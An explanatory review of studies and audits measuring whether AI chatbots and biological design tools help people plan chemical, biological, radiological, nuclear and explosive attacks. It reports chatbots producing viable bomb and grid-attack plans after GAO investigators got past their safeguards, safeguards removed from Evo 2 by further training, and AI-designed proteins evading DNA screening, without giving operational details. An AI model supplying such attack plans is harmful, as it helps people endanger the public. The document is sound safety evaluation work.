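In 2026 several scientists gave the New York Times transcripts of their conversations with leading chatbots. According to Alexe, the chatbots discussed obtaining, assembling and spreading harmful microbes. One gave an answer of several thousand words that resembled a laboratory protocol, though experts noticed technical errors in it. The developers replied that many of the tests had used older models and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm.

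The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards sometimes fail, but they can't show uplift, because nobody attempted the same task without a chatbot. The testers were specialists who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. A beginner might have asked vaguer questions and believed the errors. Newspapers also have little reason to print dull or useless answers, so readers can't tell how typical the alarming ones are.

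An accurate chatbot answer may add little to published information. Alexe compared one chatbot's account of a virus with the scientific literature and found it broadly consistent with public knowledge, but not a complete protocol. Alexe thinks such answers could still help someone with relevant training connect scattered facts. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing trained people who have a chatbot with trained people who don't.

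### The planning trials of 2024

In one of the first such comparisons, RAND, an American research institute, had small groups play attackers and plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts scored each plan's biological and practical feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to the training company AI CERTs, the groups with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time.

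RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change" the risk. However, the study could have missed a real effect because the scores depended heavily on who was in each group, a weakness that RAND acknowledges in a passage quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The group that scored highest concentrated on getting past the models' safeguards, but one group is too few to show whether the model or the people caused the high score.

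OpenAI ran a larger trial with individuals instead of groups. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, according to *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and its GPT-4 model for tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

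Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organisations might have overstated their findings. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it had tested only whether the models helped people write a plan. Both trials also used models that developers have long since replaced, so the trials are now of interest mainly for their designs.

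### Examinations for models

Testing a model costs much less than recruiting a hundred people for a study. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems in virus research, such as why an experiment went wrong, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones. A question with four statements has 16 possible answers, and one with ten has 1,024, so guesses are rarely correct.

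The leading model in the original 2025 test scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering questions in their own areas, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the experts.

Open-weight models have since reached higher scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on the 107 text-only questions in a July 2026 version of the test. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4 per cent, Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52 per cent, and human experts scored 21.1 per cent. These scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025 because they leave out the 172 questions that require images. But human experts scored almost the same on both sets of questions, which suggests that the questions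 are about equally hard.

These scores show that models know a great deal about laboratory work, but a virologist who answers only a fifth of the questions correctly can still do the job. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask a colleague, whereas in a laboratory they would have days, colleagues and a chance to try again. The test therefore measures how well someone recalls and reasons about rare details, which is only part of laboratory work.

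Models' scores also depend on the form of the question. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model it tested beat the average human score of 40 per cent on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. (That average is far above the virologists' 22 per cent, so the two sets or their scoring must differ.) OpenAI also took 108 questions in which a published laboratory procedure contained a serious mistake, and asked models to explain the fix in their own words instead of choosing from a list. On these, every model scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. Someone whose experiment has failed also has to find the fix without a list of options, which is harder than recognising a correct answer.

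### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help people on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, each working either with or without models. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

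Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as "4.16× more accurate". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18 per cent. Models of attack risk should not use the odds ratio to multiply probabilities directly, because the same ratio would raise a 50 per cent chance only to 81 per cent.

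On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3 per cent with models and 10.4 per cent without. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But on most tests the best model alone scored higher than novices using models, so the novices were often making the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

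Access to models did not improve scores on one task, which involved designing a virus experiment. People without models scored 58.2 per cent on average, and people with them scored 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task depended on, and they suggest that this turned a search into a reading exercise. If they are right, a large part of what models offer a novice is finding and explaining the relevant source, and a person who already has the source gains much less. The evidence is weak, though, because part of the instructions was accidentally missing and the models sometimes refused to help.

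The novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100 per cent sure, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for those without. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that a beginner cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong. An error that would lose one mark in an examination can waste weeks in a laboratory, and the person may never work out which step was at fault.

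The ten people without scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions, so those results depend on a very small group. Some participants had also worked on testing AI models before. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. That figure is worrying, but it comes from what people wrote about their work. Many of the questions also left out the most hazardous material, so they may rarely have triggered the safeguards.

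Reflection AI tested newer models on a task closer to an attacker's. It gave 20 people without scientific training, none with more than an undergraduate degree, five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, and they had no other source of information. An expert graded the plans on 14 elements that a workable plan should cover. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

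Reflection concluded that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot support this, since it had no comparison group using only the internet. The company was also testing its own product before release. The results do show that a model's high exam scores don't automatically translate into success for its users, because both models beat virologists on the written test and most novices using them still failed. But with one success in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average user also matters less to the danger than the unusual one, because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

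Gupta and colleagues' study of 527 people, which covered biology and three other domains, also ended with written plans. An expert can judge a plan sound even if the person who wrote it would fail to carry it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used ChatGPT o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

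On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time. On a second attempt, one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with the model and two of five without it, although the paper reports three of five for the group without it. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

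The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only model avoided this mistake, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials concentrate on how AI helps and where it fails, because laboratory trials will rarely be large enough to support firm statistical conclusions.

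Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The graders did not know which group a sample came from.

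The tasks used harmless materials to mimic the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured genetic material. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

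The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The p-value was 0.759, so if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, which suggests that models helped people to get started and get further, even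 if few reached the end.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The result suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval, which under the model has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore lower the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it, and the model gives about an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

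The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated success, predicting rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. This is a reason for caution about estimates of biological risk that rely on expert forecasts, including Righetti's.

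| Study | People | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Small groups | Plan an attack | Models available before 2024 | 0.22 points lower with AI on a nine-point scale (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI | 100 biologists and students | Research the stages of creating a threat | GPT-4 | At most a mild uplift; inconclusive |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and programming tasks | Mid-2025 models | Accuracy about 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
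| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Five-hour laboratory plan | Beam and Kimi K3, 2026 | 17 of 20 scored zero; no internet-only group |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory task | ChatGPT o1 | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Mid-2025 models | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

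Specialists write exam questions in technical language and include the details that matter, but a novice whose cells are dying does not know which details those are. They may describe the wrong symptom or fail to notice the right one. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants in their trial never drew out all the information the models could have given them. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of the cells might have given a model more information than a beginner's description.

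Wrong answers also matter more in a laboratory. When people in the AI group asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show physical techniques, such as how to handle a dish of cells without contaminating it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think that the models were helping them less, while the internet group, which had no models, became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

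These results give some support to people who think that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be much harder, because students traditionally learn it by working beside someone experienced. The need for hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier at some steps than they assume, and the slow, error-prone work of assembling DNA may be a stronger one.

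A study can also miss a real gain from AI when a task has several steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task requires both the right instructions and the skill to carry them out. If AI raises the chance of getting the right instructions from 50 to 80 per cent, and a beginner carries them out correctly 10 per cent of the time, the chance of success rises from 5 to 8 per cent, a relative increase of 60 per cent. In two groups of 77 people, though, that would mean about four successes against six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

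The trials also leave out much of what an attacker would face, which makes the tasks easier than a real attempt. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and nobody had to work in secret or carry one step's product through to the next. But the participants had only four hours a day for eight weeks and no strong reason to persist, whereas a committed attacker might spend years.

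Few trained people took part in the newer trials, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, those with some university biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. CRISPR-GPT, a system that combines several AI agents, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Those researchers already knew how to work in a laboratory, so their success is weak evidence about beginners, but they resemble the mid-level actors who worry some biosecurity researchers most.

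### Mid-2025 models and late-2026 models

Hong and colleagues tested the best models of summer 2025, and people can now download open-weight models that score higher in virology than those did. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, and Reflection AI says its own trial is at an early stage. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

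Some of the obstacles they found should fade as models improve. A better model, or one connected to specialised software, can avoid errors in DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems trained on biological data already make far fewer of them. People are also getting more practice with chatbots, and the participants in 2025 had only a four-hour introduction.

Other obstacles depend less on the model. Better answers do not give a beginner manual skill, and experiments with living cells take the same number of days whatever software is used. Robots might reduce the need for manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as a person does. Such equipment is expensive and uncommon, and someone has to set it up, so for now it is more likely to help a well-funded laboratory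 than a lone novice.

An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the evidence on AI and biological weapons as "limited and contested". Four months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said that controlled studies and new tests suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies need to confirm this. That fairly describes the computer-based results. The best trial of laboratory work so far found a modest benefit at most, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. The trial makes it unlikely that AI gave novices a very large benefit in mid-2025, but it can't rule one out for late 2026.

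Anthropic acted on less certain evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards partly because its small internal trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

### Biological design tools

All of these trials tested general-purpose language models. There seem to be no comparable trials of people using biological design tools, so most of the evidence about those tools comes from surveys of what they can do and who can get them.

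*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many of them appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The researchers examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component, meaning that anyone could obtain and alter part of the tool. They found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely its developers shared it, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier tools.

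The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more alarming figures, which appear to come from the same survey: 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. With 57 tools, that is 13 tools, eight of them fully open source. Eight freely available tools could still matter a great deal, but the percentages make the group sound larger than it is. "High potential for misuse" is experts' judgement of what a tool could do, and nobody has shown that a person could cause harm with one.

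According to the same report, another survey found safeguards in only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools, or about 11 of them. Many of the others may not need any. Software that predicts the shape of a plant enzyme, for example, is unlikely to help an attacker. The safeguards that developers do add can be fragile. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from across the living world, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the published model further, though the result was only modestly good at recognising certain variants of the COVID-19 virus.

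Scientists used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for new versions of a small virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked when the team built and tested them. The designs were similar to known viruses, and viruses that infect bacteria are not dangerous to people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and showing that it worked. A human pathogen would have to multiply inside a person, get past the immune system and spread to others, and a new design may do none of these.

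The same tools have medical uses. Researchers have used one to design a more stable form of a protein from H5N1 bird flu, and such improvements can help vaccine makers. A ban on design tools would stop this work too, so much of the policy effort has focused on the step where a digital design is made into physical material.

Scientists usually order the DNA needed to make a design from a company, and many companies check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that AI can produce designs that may work even though they don't resemble any sequence on file. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers tested this with computer-generated variants of known harmful proteins and found that some screening programs missed many of them. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. It warned the makers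 of the programs before publishing, and they released updates that caught most of the variants. The updates protect only the companies that install them, and the makers will have to keep updating the programs as design tools improve.

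## What do tests show for chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats?

Researchers have tested AI on biology far more often than on the other four classes. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. The exception, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, covered a mix of CBRN topics and found no significant uplift from the Claude 3 model.

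The public evidence on the other classes therefore comes mostly from two projects in 2026. Gupta and colleagues compared people who planned CBRN attacks with and without a model. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of four popular chatbots but had no comparison group.

### A planning trial in four domains

Gupta and colleagues wanted participants who knew a little about the subject. In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course in the subject but not finished a degree in it. In the nuclear domain, they needed no coursework and were ineligible if they had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they thought beginners could not act on a model's instructions, and excluded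 specialists because specialists could plan an attack without a model.

This narrow band suits a company that wants to know whether its model would create new attackers, but it probably excludes many of the partly trained people who most worry some biosecurity researchers.

The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and 527 produced usable plans. They assigned each participant a harmful agent, a target and the life story of a fictional attacker, and the participant wrote a plan in that attacker's voice. In three domains, the goal was to harm at least 100 people. In the nuclear scenario, participants planned how to obtain enough material for one weapon and smuggle it across a border, but not how to build or use the weapon.

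There were three groups in each domain:

- The control group planned for one six-hour day with internet search and no model.
- The treatment group planned for one six-hour day with the model.
- The crossover group planned for a day without the model, then came back for four hours and revised their plans with it.

This design measures how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch, by comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without the model on the first day. It also measures how much the model helps the crossover group improve a plan they already have, by comparing their first and second versions.

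At least two scientific experts and two security experts graded each plan. The security experts had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing. Graders were not told whether a plan's author had used a model, and staff had removed remarks that would have revealed it, but a grader might still have recognised a chatbot's phrasing. If two graders disagreed widely, another expert also scored the plan.

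The graders scored each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had worked, as in a risk model's chain of probabilities. The scientists judged accuracy, completeness and the chance of success, while the security experts judged the chances of police intervention and of completing the non-scientific work. Both panels then estimated the whole plan's chance of success. They were not supposed to mark a plan down for being brief, since a real attacker would have weeks or months to fill in the details.

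### The 10 per cent rule

Under the study's rule, a model gave "material uplift" if it improved at least one of these scores by a statistically significant amount that was also at least 10 per cent of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, a rise from 20 to 28 would be too small, even if it were statistically significant. The improvement had to meet both conditions in two tasks, writing a plan from scratch and revising one.

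Gupta and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when a study makes many. Without it, comparing twenty scores at the usual 5 per cent level would produce one significant difference on average, even if the model had no effect.

The rule's threshold of 10 percentage points protects against false alarms, but it could miss a gain that matters. A model that raised the chance of a successful attack from 5 to 10 per cent would fall below the threshold, even though it would double the expected number of successful attacks. A threshold based on ratios would include this case, but it would also include a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which graders can't estimate reliably.

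### Results by domain

Only the radiological domain met the study's criteria for material uplift.

| Domain | Participants | Material uplift? | Model-assisted work rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of release, with the historical benchmark | Estimated chance of 100 or more casualties, with the historical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% | 11% (benchmark 55%) | 11% (benchmark 3%) |
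| Biological | 139 | No | 19% | 7% (benchmark 26%) | 2.6% (benchmark 4%) |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% | 23% (benchmark 7%) | 21% (benchmark 2%) |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% | 8% (benchmark 17%) | Not part of the scenario |

The last two columns cover only plans that people wrote or revised with the model. Each figure is the lower of the two expert panels' average estimates. In the nuclear row, the estimate is the chance of obtaining the material and smuggling it out.

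Gupta and colleagues describe biology as the domain of least concern. This means that in their study the model did little to improve biological plans, and the scientists thought few of those plans would work. It is not a good measure of how dangerous biological weapons are. The model helped most with radiological devices, which would probably kill far fewer people than biological weapons.

In chemical tests, experts rated 69 per cent of the model-assisted work as expert-level or better, but the model gave participants no material uplift. Participants with only the internet may have found equally good information, or those with the model may have been unable to use what it gave them.

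The researchers also checked whether the model gave any technical instructions, and found that it did in at least 96 per cent of cases in every domain. This check was very easy to pass because a conversation needed only an instructional word such as "steps" and a scientific word such as "gram". It might therefore have counted harmless conversations, such as one about baking bread.

People who revised their chemical plans with the model scored higher in one respect, the non-scientific side of the attack, but the gain fell short of the threshold. Gupta and colleagues argue that scientific help matters more for chemical and biological attacks, while help with secrecy and logistics matters more for nuclear smuggling.

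### How reliable is the radiological result?

The radiological result does not clearly satisfy the study's rule, which requires gains both in writing a plan from scratch and in revising one. Gupta and colleagues describe significant radiological gains only for plans that people wrote from scratch, and their recommendations mention only this kind of help. The scientists also gave a higher average chance of release to radiological plans written with the model from the start (28 per cent) than to plans revised with it (17 per cent). The researchers do not explain why the model helped in this domain, and they list finding out as a high priority.

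In the test of revision, no group came back for a second day with the internet alone, so the crossover group had ten hours in total and nobody else had more than six. A plan might improve even without the model's help because its author had a night to think about it and four more hours to work on it. The chemical gain mentioned above came from this comparison, so part of it may not be due to the model. The comparison of plans written from scratch is fairer because both sides had the same amount of time.

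The historical benchmarks are even weaker. They come from START's record of real plots and differ greatly between domains because some kinds of plot have led to use much more often than others. The radiological plans passed partly because their bar for release was about one-eighth of the chemical one. If the two benchmarks had been swapped, the chemical plans, at 11 per cent, would have passed, and the radiological plans, at 23 per cent, would have failed.

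The real plotters also differed from the volunteers, who all worked from scenarios the researchers had written. The plotters chose their own targets, and some wanted to hurt only one person. The scientists gave chemical plans an 11 per cent chance of release and the same chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would hurt at least 100 people. Only about one in twenty real releases did. The difference between the two groups may explain this gap, but the scientists may also have overestimated what an amateur's release would do.

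The researchers applied the benchmarks only to plans made with the model's help, so a model can pass them without giving any uplift. Plans made with the internet alone might also have passed. Measuring what the model added requires comparing the group that used it with the group that used only the internet.

The two expert panels also disagreed, most of all about biology. The scientists gave the biological plans a 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, while the security experts gave them 19.6 per cent. The study used the scientists' estimate, which is below the 4 per cent benchmark. Averaging the two panels would give about 11 per cent, well above it. Using the scientists' estimate is reasonable for biology, because many plotters have failed to grow a microbe or keep it alive, but the result depends on that choice.

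Some of the paper's counts don't match. The three groups in the four domains add up to 531 people, but the stated total is 527. The paper lists 46 scientific experts and 32 security experts, 78 in all, but its conclusion mentions 67. This second mismatch is probably due to double counting. The paper says that the radiological and nuclear scientists were largely the same people, and counting those 11 only once gives 67.

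All of the results rest on written plans that nobody carried out. The laboratory trials in biology suggest that much can go wrong between a good answer and a working result. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' estimates are projections, which they consider an unavoidable limit of such research.

Amazon was also testing its own model before release, which gave it a commercial interest in the outcome. It published an unfavourable result anyway, which makes the study more credible. But the paper does not name the model, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or find out which product the model became.

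After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples of the problems it had found and updated the system that filters its conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again. They give no figures for the second test, such as how many people took part or how far below the thresholds the model fell, and it is unclear whether they used new scenarios. A model that has learned to refuse questions about one scenario may still answer questions about another.

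### The GAO's covert test

Amazon's second test cannot show how well the new safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get past them. In spring 2026, without telling the companies, the GAO tested this kind of resistance in four of the most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes the tests.

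The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving a homemade bomb and mass casualties, and the other two to one in which an attack on the electrical grid would cause economic harm. The investigators got past the safeguards on all four, and in less than 12 hours each chatbot had provided the information for an attack. The GAO judged the plans largely viable, but it has not said which chatbot produced which plan and has withheld the prompts.

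Only half of the test concerned explosives. One grid plan relied on a drone and the other on firearms, and no scenario involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The investigators checked the plans by doing their own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said that they showed the bomb instructions to the commander of a bomb squad, who confirmed that the device would detonate. This is stronger evidence than an exam score because a bomb disposal expert judged the specific instructions. But the investigators did not try every instruction, and they changed some of their checks for safety reasons.

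The plans contained mistakes. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one map put roads in the wrong place and that another plan overlooked high walls around its target. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", meaning the chatbots had invented nothing in them. That seems too generous, because the mistaken date probably came from one of those plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) describes both as built around specific dates and public events.

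The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet that covers government technology. A novice might have produced much worse plans, because a professional investigator knows which answers to trust and which gaps to fill.

The investigators tested each chatbot only once and succeeded in all four tests. If their real chance of success had been 50 per cent each time, they would still have had about a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. The result makes a very low success rate unlikely. One test of each cannot show which chatbot is safest, and the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests do not support such comparisons.

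### Plans in hours instead of weeks

The GAO accepts that the information was not new and that much of it is available online. Its main claim is that the chatbots made planning faster. CBS News quotes the report as finding that plans that "could have taken weeks or months were instead completed in hours". The GAO also found that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

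Nobody timed the same task without AI. In its reply, summarised in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic said that without this baseline the GAO had not measured uplift. According to IBTimes UK, the GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. The claim about weeks or months is therefore the investigators' judgement.

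The investigators' estimate may well be right, since they had experience to base it on and language models can quickly collect scattered facts and arrange them into a schedule. But bomb-making instructions were online long before chatbots, so someone with a search engine might also have produced a viable plan in a few days. Saving an attacker two days would worry the police much less than saving two months, because a long preparation gives them more chances to notice something.

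A fairer test would randomly assign people to plan with the internet alone or with a chatbot as well, then have bomb technicians grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Gupta and colleagues did roughly this for CBRN weapons, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial for explosives, the class that attackers use most. The evidence shows that in spring 2026 chatbots could be made to give usable help with a bomb, but how much that help adds to what people can find online is still unknown.

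### The companies' replies

All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Google noted that the investigators had used earlier models. Anthropic said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any one of them can fail. It did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but it said it could not verify the findings. In its letter, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for enough detail to reproduce them. The GAO withheld its methods from the public so that others could not copy them, but ABC News reports that the agency shared its findings with the companies on request.

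OpenAI objected that the report did not always distinguish what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. It reviewed 325 responses from the test and said three fell short of its policies. When it gave the requests behind those three responses to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the model refused them. The GAO has not independently checked this, and replaying old requests cannot show how the new model would respond to a user who keeps asking in different ways.

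Three bad responses out of 325 is less than 1 per cent, but a low average is not very reassuring here, because an attacker can ignore every refusal and keep the few answers that help. The same problem arises with figures from a company that the GAO has not named, which may be the same company. According to FedScoop, it counted more than 300 prompts and found that a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third a redirection towards something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained "the nefarious information that we were after".

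SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the investigators had used paid American accounts, which it treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. Those accounts may be less risky on average, but a person planning an attack in an American city could easily pay for a subscription.

The companies were also slow to react. According to IBTimes UK, one suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Closing an account after a few days still helps the police if the company reports what it found, but by then the user already has a plan that took less than 12 hours to write.

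Walsh pointed out that a chatbot still cannot go to the shop for the user. He expects this limit to matter less as AI agents become able to place orders and make bookings. Even then, someone would have to collect the materials and build the bomb.

### Why uranium and plutonium matter most

The physical barrier is far higher for nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a very fast chain reaction. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains too little fissile uranium, and nearly all plutonium comes from reactors, so making either material takes industrial plants on a state's scale.

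An attacker has to succeed at every step, so AI advice cannot make up for a lack of material. Poorly guarded uranium or plutonium could help a small group far more than a better chatbot could.

This is why Gupta and colleagues built their nuclear scenario around theft and smuggling. They set no minimum education for the nuclear domain because ordinary nuclear physics courses teach little about weapons design and nothing about smuggling, so a physics student has little advantage over a literature student on these questions.

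The study's 17 per cent benchmark for nuclear smuggling is the share of 23 known thefts or insider transfers in which the authorities did not recover the material. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. The benchmark covers only people who had already obtained material, so it does not show how often attempts to steal it fail. Nor does it show whether the missing amounts were enough for a weapon. The experts gave the model-assisted plans an 8 to 14 per cent chance of success, which is below the benchmark, but the benchmark is too uncertain for this to be very reassuring.

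The trial also leaves out weapons design, so it cannot show whether a model would help with that. The omission hardly matters for a small group, because a design is useless without the material. It matters much more for a government that already has enrichment plants or reactors, because that government has passed the hardest step and could use design information to save time and avoid failed tests.

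### A filter for nuclear conversations

Governments keep much of this design information secret, which makes it hard for an AI company to judge what its model should not reveal. Anthropic has worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. On 21 August 2025, after working together for over a year, they announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the classifier's purpose as distinguishing a scientist who asks Claude about reactors from a spy who wants weapons secrets.

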